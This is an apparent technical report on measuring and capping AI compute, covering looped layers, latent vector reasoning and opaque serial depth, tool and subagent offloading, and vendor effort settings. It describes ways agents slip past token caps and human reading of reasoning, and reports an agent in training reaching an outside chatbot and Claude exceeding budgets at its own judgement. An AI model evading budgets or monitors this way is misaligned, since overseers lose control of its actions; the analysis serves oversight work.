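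This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The reported mismatch is 30 to 45 times as large as the benefit, but the two are in different units, so the ratio doesn't show which matters more. The results also compare only one model per loop count, so chance in training could explain part of the fall. Nor do they show that two is the limit for loops that run one after another, since Geiping's model kept improving well beyond that.

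### Delay and memory

Running loops in sequence makes each token take longer because the chip has to fetch the core's weights from memory again for every loop. At two bytes per parameter, an H100 could read Geiping's model once in about 2 milliseconds, but 32 loops would take about 30 milliseconds. This lowers the maximum speed from about 480 tokens per second to 33, so a time limit would account for most of the extra computation.

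In LoopCoder-v2, the two-loop model does about twice as many operations per token as a single-loop model in nearly the same time, because the chip fetches the weights once for both loops and uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A token cap would therefore miss the extra computation, and a time limit would capture very little of it.

Looped models can use much less memory than a standard implementation requires. The standard implementation stores keys and values separately for every loop, so 32 loops need 32 times as much cache for the core. Geiping and colleagues instead let the loops share four slots per token and saw no loss on a test of conversation. Chen discards each loop's keys and values once the loop ends, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops. The cache for 64 reasoning tokens written by a GPT-2 model took up two to three times as much memory as Chen's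 entire core.

### Steps that take up a position but carry no text

Chen explains that pause tokens and continuous thought, unlike depth recurrence, add computation to an ordinary stack of layers without looping it. Pause tokens are tokens with no meaning of their own that a developer appends to the input. The model can process them in parallel, so they add operations without lengthening the chain of dependent steps.

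Continuous thought, the method of a system called Coconut, does lengthen the chain. Coconut feeds the model's last internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token at the end of each pass. This lets each step pass on more information. In a model with the dimensions of Geiping's, choosing one of 65,536 tokens conveys 16 bits, while a vector of 5,280 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 84,000. A model would use only a small part of that capacity, but it could still need fewer steps than if it wrote tokens.

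Each pause token or vector step takes up one position in the sequence and needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary token. A cap on the number of positions the model processes therefore includes both, while a cap on only the text it returns would leave them out.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Agents can also skip the text they would normally send each other. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model reads a question and passes its key-value cache to a second model, which writes the answer. Because the two models store information differently, a trained adapter first converts the cache into the second model's format.

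The converted caches were an estimated 27.2 to 30.2 megabytes per question, roughly 7,000 to 9,500 times as large as the written messages, which were 3.17 to 3.95 kilobytes. The sending model wrote no tokens, compared with about 1,000 in the text version.

A model with 8 billion parameters and one with 4 billion together scored 83% on a mathematics test when the larger sent its cache to the smaller and both had the question, compared with 63% when they communicated in text. Sending the cache also reduced computation from 34 trillion operations per question to about 8 trillion, though this estimate excludes attention and the adapter's arithmetic. Text still did better on a general-knowledge test and on most of the medical comparisons. The cache method also needs a new adapter for every pair of models.

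Two models that exchange caches instead of text read and write fewer tokens and also compute less, so the exchange doesn't hide a large amount of arithmetic from a token cap. But it no longer includes a readable message. A supervisor could read four kilobytes of English in about three minutes but can't read 30 megabytes of keys and values.

### How serious the gap is

| Design | Extra tokens counted | Extra arithmetic | Extra delay |
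|---|---|---|---|
| 32 loops in sequence instead of one | None | 14 times as much per token | About 14 times as long per token |
| Two parallel loops instead of one | None | About twice as much per token | Little |
| One pause token | One, if the cap counts every position | One ordinary token's worth | Little |
| One step of continuous thought | One, if the cap counts every position | One ordinary token's worth | One pass |
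| A cache sent in place of text | None for the message | Less than with text | Not measured |

A token cap already permits differences similar to this factor of 14 between models of different sizes. For a developer who wants the most capable model under a token cap, adding parameters is usually better than adding loops. If the exponent from Schwethelm and colleagues held at 32 loops, four times as many as they tested, Geiping's model would be as capable as an ordinary model with about 9 billion parameters but would do as much arithmetic as one with 50 billion. Loops make more sense when memory is scarce, as on a phone.

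A model's parameter count stays the same from one request to the next, but its loop count can change without any visible sign. A tester might measure a model at 8 loops and set a token cap based on that measurement. If the provider later ran the model at 64 loops, the same cap would allow seven times as many operations.

None of these studies documents a commercial frontier model that loops its layers or reasons in vectors. The models they test are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. This is weak evidence about what the leading companies use, since they generally don't publish their designs. An outsider can't tell whether a closed model uses these methods from its speed or scores, because faster chips or better training could produce the same pattern. Claims that it does are therefore rumours unless the developer confirms them.

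*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026; earlier version on the Redwood Research blog) proposes that companies disclose how far their architectures allow latent reasoning. If they did, testers would at least know when a token count was likely to be misleading.

### Counting loops

Counting the loops as well takes only a small change to the formula for nominal operations. A model that runs its loop r times does 2 × (parameters outside the loop + r × parameters inside it) operations per token, plus attention, instead of 2N.

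Loop and layer counts don't measure compute well unless they account for the size of each loop or layer. A developer could halve the number of loops by putting twice as many layers in the core, without changing the computation. Layers also differ in size between models. Over 100,000 tokens, Geiping's model at 32 loops makes 13.2 million layer passes, while Llama 70B makes 8 million. By layer count, the looped model does 65% more work, but it does about 30% fewer operations.

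Compute is easy to count for an open model because the tester can look up the size of the core and set the number of loops, r, before the run. Setting r in advance makes it a hard cap. Chen also sets r from outside the model, partly because a comparison model that learned when to stop did so too early, after about 4.5 loops on paths that needed 8 to 12.

For a closed model, the provider would have to disclose the size of the core and how many loops each request used. If the number of loops varies by token, the provider would have to report the total over all tokens, because counting every token at the maximum could greatly overstate the operations. If Geiping's model could use up to 32 loops but averaged 12, counting at the maximum would overstate its operations by a factor of 2.5.

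### Whether a token cap rewards hidden computation

A tight token cap gives developers a reason to move computation into a model's layers. Once the model has used up its tokens, looping through its layers more times may still improve its answers, while writing more reasoning would exceed the cap. Developers have reasons to do this even without a cap. Geiping and colleagues point out that this latent reasoning needs no specially written training examples and works with a shorter context.

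Giving up written reasoning would currently make models much less accurate. The two-loop version of LoopCoder-v2 scored 35.4% on a set of programming problems without written reasoning and 62.3% with it. Yang and colleagues conclude that loops and written steps complement each other. Under a token cap, a developer would therefore probably use all the permitted text and add loops, so each written step would involve more hidden computation.

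A cap on operations removes the incentive to use loops that a token budget doesn't count, but it can discourage readable text for a different reason. The pair of agents that exchanged caches used less than a quarter of the operations of the pair that wrote messages, so under the same cap it could answer about four times as many questions.

Losing written reasoning matters because it lets supervisors notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. Vectors are much harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues plotted how their model's vectors changed from loop to loop. Many settled at a fixed point, while others, such as the one for the number 3 in an arithmetic question, moved in circles. Such plots can show where the model does more work, but not what it has concluded.

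Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. It measures how much unreadable reasoning an architecture allows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a way to calculate an upper limit on it. In an ordinary language model, the chain grows with the number of layers, because the model has to write a token at the end of each pass. A high value shows that a model's design would allow it to reason in secret, but not that it does so.

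By this measure, Geiping's model can run about 132 layers between tokens when it loops 32 times. It can also start each token from the previous token's final vectors instead of random ones, which saves a loop or two per token. The unreadable chain then continues from one token to the next and is about 12,800 layers long after the model has written 100 tokens.

Some alternatives to writing one token at a time lose less transparency. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which drafts many tokens together and revises them over several passes. The researchers concluded that it keeps most of the transparency benefits of written reasoning, but warned that different training or a different architecture could make later models much more opaque.

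A rule could therefore limit operations and opaque depth separately. For example, it might allow 10 quadrillion operations per task but no more than 150 layers without readable output. Geiping's model could then run 32 loops per token, but it couldn't carry its vectors from one token to the next.

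## Computation outside the metered model: tools, code and subagents

Limits on a model's operations or on the depth of its unreadable reasoning cover only the model. An agent can also use very few tokens to start computation elsewhere, by running a program, calling another AI system or launching a training job. This computation can be negligible or thousands of times larger than the model's own.

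### A short program that runs a long search

Suppose a delivery company asks an agent for the shortest round trip through 20 stops. The agent's model has 70 billion parameters, reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 400-token program that checks every possible route. At 140 billion operations per token, the model does about 196 trillion operations, ignoring attention.

With n stops, there are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips. Calculating the length of one trip and comparing it with the shortest so far takes about n operations. The table assumes one processor core does 10 billion operations per second.

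| Stops | Operations by the program | Compared with the model's own | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 trillion | 0.05 times | 17 minutes |
| 18 | 3.2 quadrillion | 16 times | 4 days |
| 20 | 1.2 quintillion | 6,200 times | 4 years |

The program is the same in each row, so the model's token count barely changes. A thousand cores could finish the search for 20 stops in about 34 hours.

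The agent could also have written a faster program. A standard method that stores the best partial routes solves the 20-stop problem in roughly 420 million steps, which takes less than a second. So the number of outside operations is a poor measure of how much the agent gains from them.

When a model writes and runs a program that searches for an answer, a token cap counts only the code and the answer the program prints. Nominal FLOPs also leave out the search, because they are calculated from the model's token count. A hardware counter for floating-point operations would still miss some programs. For example, a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, does almost no floating-point arithmetic.

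Ordinary code can also replace model calls completely. The software-testing system built by Lalan and colleagues uses simple rules to produce test cases. On about 62% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, those test cases were good enough that the system's search needed no extra model calls.

### How much work AlphaEvolve's evaluators do

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with a large amount of ordinary computation. The model writes variants of a program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and some of the best go into the model's next prompts. Google made the system generally available in July 2026, and customers supply their own scoring function, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

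Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In the mode they used most, each variant is a search program with a fixed time (100 seconds, for example) to find the best mathematical object it can. They write that one slow model call triggers a "massive cheap computation" over millions of candidates. On one of the simpler problems, the model calls needed to beat the published result cost only a few dollars.

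The size of this computation relative to the model's own depends on the hardware. A 70B model that reads 20,000 tokens of earlier programs and writes 2,000 tokens of new code performs about 3.1 quadrillion operations. A 100-second search on one core adds about 1 trillion, or 0.03% of that.

However, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that it is feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each candidate, since the system needs only thousands of samples from the model. On single processor cores, 100 hours would add 3.6 quadrillion operations, slightly more than the model call uses. On H100 chips, the same hours could add as many as 360 quintillion, more than 100,000 times what the model call uses. These figures are not estimates of what Google used.

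### Calls to other engines and models

An agent choosing a chess move can call a chess engine instead of working through the position in text. The agent then writes a few dozen tokens, while the engine examines millions of positions.

Agents can also pass work to other AI systems. AlphaEvolve discovered a construction, which Georgiev and colleagues then gave to Google's Deep Think. Deep Think proved the construction correct, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. A token cap on AlphaEvolve's own model would not have counted the work done by Deep Think or AlphaProof.

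When an agent calls another language model, the agent's token count includes the question and the reply, but not the other model's reasoning. A money limit includes the call if it is on the same bill. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, point out that providers can also hide calls to other models and tools behind a single answer, so a customer may not know how many systems worked on it.

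Agents may also reach models that nobody meant them to use. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training had reached an outside chatbot.

### How many tokens subagents use

Subagents are language models too, so software can count their tokens, but if it counts only the main agent's tokens, it can miss most of the computation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts subagents to carry out parts of it. In the company's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or roughly 3.75 times as many as single agents.

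Other comparisons put the token use of multi-agent systems at about 1.6 to 11 times that of a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios of 1.6 to 6.2, depending on how the agents communicate. Elsewhere the paper uses the same figures for messages or turns, so the token ratios are uncertain. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), which tests methods for diagnosing patients from clinical notes, a single agent used about 1,900 tokens per note and several multi-agent methods used 17,000 to 20,000.

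Anthropic's guide to agent teams, in which several Claude Code sessions work together, says only that these teams use "significantly more tokens" than one session. MindStudio's *Why Claude Code Sub-Agents Cost 7x More Tokens* gives a figure of about seven times for teams whose members run in plan mode, and attributes it to other Anthropic documentation.

Token use can grow faster than the number of agents because they read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for how many separate answers from a single model use the same number of tokens as a debate. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' messages from the previous round, the number is

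KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 35 separate answers. If each agent rereads all the earlier rounds, the number rises to about 52.

### Experiments and saved results

Agents that do research also start training jobs and other experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs in METR's study. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a setup that runs each evaluation as a separate job on a powerful machine, with AI chips if needed. Such a job can continue after the agent gives its answer, so a time limit on the agent may not cover all of the job's running time.

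A training job can also produce something useful for later tasks. If an agent uses 50 chip-hours to train a small model to recognise faulty parts, it can run the model in its next task with a tiny fraction of that compute.

Saved results have the same effect without any training. In AlphaEvolve, each new search program tries to improve on the best object any earlier program has found. If one capped run saves that object in a file and another run opens it, the second run benefits from all the earlier searching, but its budget counts only the reading of the file.

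In the following table, we assume that software counts the main model's tokens, calculates FLOPs from that count, and stops timing when the agent gives its final answer.

| Outside computation | Tokens | FLOPs | Elapsed time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search or solver program | Only the code and its output | Only for those tokens | The wait, but not the number of cores | Only if the agent pays for the machine |
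| A specialised engine or another hosted model | Only the request and reply | Only for those tokens | The wait | Only if the call is on the same bill |
| Subagents | Only messages to and from the main agent | Only for those tokens | The wait, but not how many run at once | Yes, if they share the bill |
| Training and experiment jobs | Only the code and the results the agent reads | Only for those tokens | Only until the agent answers | Only if the agent pays for the machine |
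| Results saved in an earlier run | Only reading them | Only for those tokens | Only reading them | Only reading them |

Dollars cover more of this computation than tokens, FLOPs or wall-clock time do, as long as the agent pays for everything it uses. None of the four units includes the work that went into saved results.

### One budget for every subagent

The token use of subagents is the easiest gap to close. Suppose each agent has its own budget of 1 million tokens and can start ten subagents, each of which can start ten more. The 111 agents can then use 111 million tokens. With an inherited budget, all of them share the original million. The software deducts each call from the budgets of the calling agent and every agent above it, as Agent libOS does, and refuses the call if any of those budgets is too low.

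Anthropic used prompts to set an advisory budget for the number of subagents in its research system. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The company then told the lead agent to use one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for comparisons and more than ten for complex research.

A major benefit of subagents is that they let a system use more tokens. An inherited budget takes this benefit away, but a cap is supposed to limit such gains. Anthropic's multi-agent system did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test, and Anthropic attributes such gains mainly to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

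Subagents often don't help when budgets are equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require combining several facts, and the single agents did at least as well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found that multi-agent systems scored about 4 percentage points lower, on average, than a single model that gave several answers or had a matched budget.

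In one of the reviewed studies, a debate among five agents used more computation than a majority vote on their first answers and was less accurate. Across 14 combinations of model and test, the debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, while the vote, taken before the debate began, was right 74.7% of the time. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time.

Dividing the work can still help when the parts are independent. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same limit on total steps. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for single agents. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. An inherited budget still lets an agent use subagents on tasks with independent parts.

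When subagents run on models of different sizes, their shared budget is better measured in nominal operations or dollars than in tokens. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, for example, suggests sending some subagents' work to faster, lower-cost models like Haiku.

### Limiting what tools can do

An inherited budget for model calls doesn't cover the route-finding program. A tester can limit that program's computation through the sandbox, the closed environment where the agent's code runs. The limit should be on processor time, the total seconds that all processes use across all cores. Lalan and colleagues already run their tests in a sandbox with limits on memory and running time.

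One core-hour allows about 36 trillion operations, or 18% of the model's own computation in the delivery example, so the outside computation stays small. An hour on an H100 allows up to 3.6 quintillion operations, about 18,000 times the model's own computation. AI chips therefore need a separate, much stricter limit.

Neither limit covers work on another computer. A program can send a problem to a remote service and wait for the answer while using almost no processor time in the sandbox. A closed list of permitted tools can prevent this if the sandbox has no other connection to the internet. Claude Code, for instance, lets users restrict which tools a subagent can use.

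The list has to leave out general-purpose tools or limit them in some other way. A tool that reads files does a bounded job, but a Python interpreter can run almost any search, and a web browser can reach other AI systems. Removing the interpreter would make most coding agents useless, because they need to run code to test it. For such agents, it is sensible to block outside services and limit the interpreter's processor time.

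A tester could also charge every tool call to the budget at a set rate. Sun and colleagues similarly define a fair charge as the number of tokens times a token rate plus the number of calls times a call rate. They list a research service that charges $9 for 1,000 credits and uses one credit for each web page it analyses.

A fixed rate per call works when all calls do about the same amount of computation. The route-finding program takes one call whether it has 16 stops or 20, but the 20-stop search does more than 100,000 times as many operations. A rate that suits the smaller search therefore greatly undercounts the larger one.

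Setting a maximum size for each call and counting that maximum against the budget solves this problem. In AlphaEvolve, every evaluation has a fixed time budget, so total processor hours are proportional to the number of model calls, as Georgiev and colleagues note. A call limited to 100 seconds on one core does at most about as many operations as a 70B model does for seven tokens. In the same time, an H100 could do as many operations as the model does for more than 700,000 tokens, so the amount counted has to depend on the machine.

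According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a user can cap the number of programs, up to 100,000, and the total running time, up to seven days, but neither limit accounts for the size of the machine. Ten thousand evaluations on a single core would count the same toward the program cap as ten thousand on a group of AI chips. Deducting the maximum for each call from the budget would account for machine size, but it would also deduct the full amount from an agent's budget for calls that finish in a second.

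### Where a task begins and ends

All these rules depend on what counts as one task. A task can reasonably be said to begin when the user's request arrives and end when the system has answered and every process it started has stopped. This definition includes jobs left running in the background, but the user or the agent can still divide a large project into many requests.

Anthropic's project to build a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) shows how much it matters whether a cap applies to each session or to the whole project. According to the vendor Proxify, 16 agents worked on it in 2,000 sessions over two weeks, using about 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. That averages about 70,000 output tokens per session. Under a cap of 200,000 output tokens per session, the average session would have used about a third of its budget,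 even though the whole project used 700 times that cap.

If each session has a budget of B, then n sessions can use n × B in total, whether B is measured in tokens, FLOPs, minutes or dollars.

Splitting work across sessions adds overhead, since each session has to read what the last one left behind. With a cap of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens of notes, reading the notes takes only 5% of the budget. The overhead is higher for work that is hard to summarise, such as a long investigation with many unresolved questions. It is very low for a search like AlphaEvolve's, where the next session may need only the best object found so far.

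One response is to record with each saved result the number of tokens used to produce it. If a run uses 4 million tokens to make a table of solutions, any later run that opens the table would start with 4 million tokens already counted. This works for a simple chain of sessions. But if 50 unrelated tasks use the table, adding the full 4 million to each task counts the same work 50 times, and nobody can divide the tokens fairly without knowing how many tasks will use the table.

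The rule also needs a cutoff, because every program and every trained model is a saved result of earlier computation. A simple cutoff would exempt anything that existed before the request, but a user could then have the table made first and make the real request afterwards.

A weekly limit per project or per user avoids having to define a task. It would have applied to the C compiler as a whole, but it would also stop a user who had spent the week on hundreds of small, unrelated questions. A user could get around it by opening a second account.

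Software can prevent an agent from splitting its own work by not letting it start new sessions or leave files for later ones. A person can still divide a job into ten requests, but they can check each result before asking for the next.

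## Whether the token budgets and effort settings of current products hold

Most people who use AI models rely on the controls that come with the model, rather than writing software to share one budget among subagents or count tool calls against it. Some of these controls are requests for the model to do more or less work, while others cut off its output at a set point.

### Anthropic's three controls

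Anthropic's effort setting has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It affects everything the model writes, including tool calls, and Hallie says that at low effort Claude tends to ask the user for context instead of using tokens to find it. No level specifies a number of tokens, so the setting has no limit for the model to exceed.

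A task budget does have a number, which the developer sets at 20,000 tokens or more, according to Anthropic's *Task budgets*. The server shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left. Thinking, tool calls, tool results and visible text all count against the budget, but each piece counts only once, however often the software resends it. The earlier twenty-round run would therefore use about 48,000 tokens of its budget, although the model's inputs and outputs total 590,000.

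A task budget relies on the model to stop when the countdown runs out. Anthropic warns that Claude may exceed the budget to finish an action when stopping halfway would cause more trouble, but gives no figures for how often or by how much. Each new user message starts a fresh budget, although for now the countdown includes earlier history that remains in the context. Task budgets are in beta and work only through Anthropic's API, so they aren't available in Claude Code.

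The third control is max_tokens, the hard cap on each response, which counts thinking as well as visible text.

### What other companies offer

OpenAI and Google both offer a named reasoning level and a hard limit on output. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the hard limit before the model has written anything visible, so the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. It suggests leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. Google's *Gemini thinking* notes that its output limit doesn't change the planned amount of thinking, so a low limit can cut the thinking off partway.

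Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its controls. The table includes the settings of one hosting company, Tinfoil, and of vLLM, a program for serving open models.

| Control | Settings in late 2026 | What it covers | Who enforces it | Can the model exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, effort | Low to max; default high, but medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Thinking, tool calls and text | The model | It sets no number |
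| Anthropic, task budget | 20,000 tokens or more; optional | Thinking, tool calls, tool results and text in one turn | The model | Yes |
| Anthropic, max_tokens | A number for each request | All output from one request | The server | No |
| OpenAI, reasoning.effort | Low to max on GPT-6.1 Sol; default medium | Reasoning | The model | It sets no number |
| OpenAI, max_output_tokens | An optional number | Reasoning, visible text and formatting in one response | The server | No |
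| Google, thinking_level | Low, medium or high on Gemini 3.8 Flash; default medium | Thinking | The model | It sets no number |
| Google, max_output_tokens | An optional number | Thinking and visible text in one response | The server | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 at Tinfoil, reasoning_effort | Default max | Reasoning | The model | It sets no number |
| gpt-oss at Tinfoil, reasoning_effort | Low, medium or high | Reasoning | The model | It sets no number |
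| vLLM, max_tokens | A number for each answer | All output in one answer | The serving software | No |

None of the hard limits in the table covers a whole task. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens per response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so twenty responses could total 2.56 million. All of these controls also leave out computation that isn't counted in tokens, such as a long search by a program the agent wrote.

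### From numbers to names

Two of the three companies used to let customers set a numeric budget for thinking. Google Cloud describes thinking_budget, the setting for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, as an upper limit on the tokens a model can use for thinking. Google introduced thinking_level with Gemini 3, and its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* says the levels are relative guidelines instead of "strict token guarantees".

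An earlier version of Anthropic's *Effort* lists the company's numeric setting, budget_tokens, as deprecated on Opus 4.6 and no longer supported on Opus 4.7. OpenAI has used named levels rather than a number since it opened its o1 model to developers in late 2024.

According to Anthropic, an effort setting is preferable to a thinking budget because it works even when thinking is off and also affects tool calls, which the budget doesn't cover. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* adds that Claude reliably performs better when it decides how much to think than when it has a fixed budget. This is plausible, although AWS sells access to Claude. Suppose a customer's easy questions need 500 tokens of thinking and the hard ones need 20,000. A fixed budget of 4,000 would be too small for the hard questions and make no difference to the easy ones.

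However, the change made it harder for customers to set a lasting limit. A customer could write a limit of 4,000 thinking tokens into a test procedure and expect it to mean roughly the same thing the next year, but the meaning of "medium" depends on how the company has trained its current model.

### The same label on different models

*CLASHarness*, a test of how AI agents handle conflicts with one another while using a computer, shows how much that can vary. *CLASHarness* (2026) reports the average number of reasoning tokens per task at three levels:

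| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,945 | 8,800 | 8,826 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 704 | 3,568 | 4,266 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,079 | 2,578 | 4,237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,002 | 1,394 | 2,359 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 717 | 1,493 | 2,291 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 184 | 553 |

At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash used 16 times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 5. Even at low effort, it used more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or either Claude model did at high. The same effort label can also correspond to different amounts of reasoning within one company's models. Opus 5 at high used about a quarter as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at high, and fewer than Opus 4.8 at low. These differences are far too large for a change of tokenizer to explain. But the table counts only reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show each model's total work. Opus 5 skipped reasoning in 76% of its tool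 calls at high effort.

Another experiment found a similar spread with different models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort averaged 7,611 reasoning tokens per trial, while Claude Opus 4.6 at max effort averaged 1,076. Within each model, the average never fell as the effort level rose.

On some models, several effort levels are the same setting. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, found that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, and that GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high. A customer who lowers the setting to save money might therefore save nothing. Hosting companies can avoid this by rejecting requests for levels that a model doesn't have. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* says the company does this so that customers don't silently get a different level.

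Companies also recalibrate effort levels. Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and advises customers to retest their settings. The default level dropped from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so software that never sets a level will run at medium after an upgrade.

A record of the effort level can be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI lets customers change the effort level partway through a conversation, but the response still shows the original level. OpenAI's pro mode makes the model do more work without changing the effort level, so a log needs to include the mode too.

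Higher effort doesn't always give better results either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort often raised the overall success rate but failed some tasks that lower effort had solved. In *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models gained 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra-high, but Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium to 24.4 at high. Qwen has a shorter context window than the other models, and longer reasoning filled it sooner.

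An effort level is a poor unit for a budget. It can help a customer spend less on one model, but two models set to "high" may do very different amounts of computation. A tester who reports an effort level should also report the tokens used.

### Teaching a model to keep to a length

Stating a token budget in the prompt gives the model a clearer target. However, *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that although a prompt can influence how long a model reasons, even an explicit budget doesn't reliably enforce the limit. This finding doesn't cover Claude's task budgets, which use a live countdown and a model trained to follow it.

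Researchers have tried two main ways to control length more directly. In early 2025, a group at Stanford and other institutions introduced budget forcing with a model called s1. Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish thinking and start to answer. Budget forcing shortens the reasoning by inserting that marker early, and lengthens it by blocking the marker and adding "Wait", which often makes the model check its work.

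Forcing s1 to continue raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems. Forcing it to stop is more useful for a budget, because this limit doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one way to do this. The software counts the reasoning tokens and, when the count reaches the budget, allows only the end marker as the next token.

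The other approach is to train the model to aim for a length. Later in 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from a score, to train a model called L1. Each practice problem came with a target length, and the score was

reward = correctness − α × |target length − actual length|

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much length matters. Suppose α is 0.0003. A right answer that misses the target by 500 tokens earns 0.85, and one that misses it by 2,000 earns 0.40. A second version treated the target as a maximum, so the model could stop early.

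This training makes large overshoots less common but can't rule them out, because the model only loses part of its reward for exceeding the budget during training, and nothing stops it from writing more tokens once it is in use. Budget forcing does stop the reasoning, but it requires control of the decoding software, which anyone running an open model has and an ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't.

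### What a cut-off does to accuracy

A hard cap on output can make a capable model look useless. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems with different caps and changed nothing else:

| Cap on output tokens | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

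With a 256-token cap, 41% of the answers were complete but 52% were correct, so some answers counted as correct even though they were cut off. The model had presumably given its result in those answers before it reached the cap.

A separate run with thinking turned on did much worse at 256 tokens, scoring 8.4%. The model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and never began its answer. Whether a cap leaves room for an answer can therefore depend on the model's configuration.

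*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats correct, incorrect and unfinished responses as three separate outcomes. If a model gets 60% right, 10% wrong and leaves 30% unfinished, a larger cap could raise its score to as much as 90%. A larger cap won't change the score of a model that gets 60% right and 40% wrong, unless the model also changes how much it thinks.

Token caps hurt some models more than others. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on mathematics with caps of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. How much a cap hurt a model depended more on how long it normally reasoned than on its accuracy without a cap.

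Quadrupling a token cap can also lead to much less than four times the token use. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), small models chose bids in auctions, and a cap of 1,024 tokens often cut them off. With a cap of 4,096, four of the models made up 99% to 100% of their shortfall. They typically stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens and reached the new cap in at most 1.1% of decisions.

Forcing a model to answer usually works better than cutting it off. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* gave models 32,000 tokens for each programming task and ended their reasoning at set points between 0 and 28,000, leaving at least 4,000 for the answer. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. Three of the smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, did better with a suitable limit on reasoning than with none. Results for other models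 were mixed, and on some tasks reasoning made the answers worse, so no single limit suits every model.

### Advice and a guarantee together

The main argument for an advisory budget is that the model can plan its work to fit. An agent told it has 10,000 tokens left can finish the function it is writing, run the tests and report what remains. Hallie calls the hard cap a blunt instrument and prefers softer guidance for this reason. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example if an agent has deleted records from one database but not yet copied them to another.

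The argument for a hard cap is that an advisory budget relies on the system to restrict itself. This hardly matters for controlling costs if a few runs go 10% over. It matters more for safety, because Claude may exceed its budget when it judges that stopping would be too disruptive, and a supervisor may disagree.

Anthropic recommends setting both a task budget and max_tokens, but even together they don't guarantee a limit for the whole task. Anthropic's sample code sets a task budget of 64,000 tokens and a max_tokens of 128,000, so a single request could use twice the task budget before the server stopped it, and the next request would be allowed another 128,000.

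Guaranteeing any cap on a whole task requires a counter in the developer's own software. For example, if a task must not exceed 100,000 tokens, the developer can tell the model it has 80,000 while the software counts every new token the model reads or writes. Before each request, the software lowers max_tokens to what is left of the 100,000. It also shortens any tool result that wouldn't fit. Most runs should then finish near 80,000, and none can pass 100,000.

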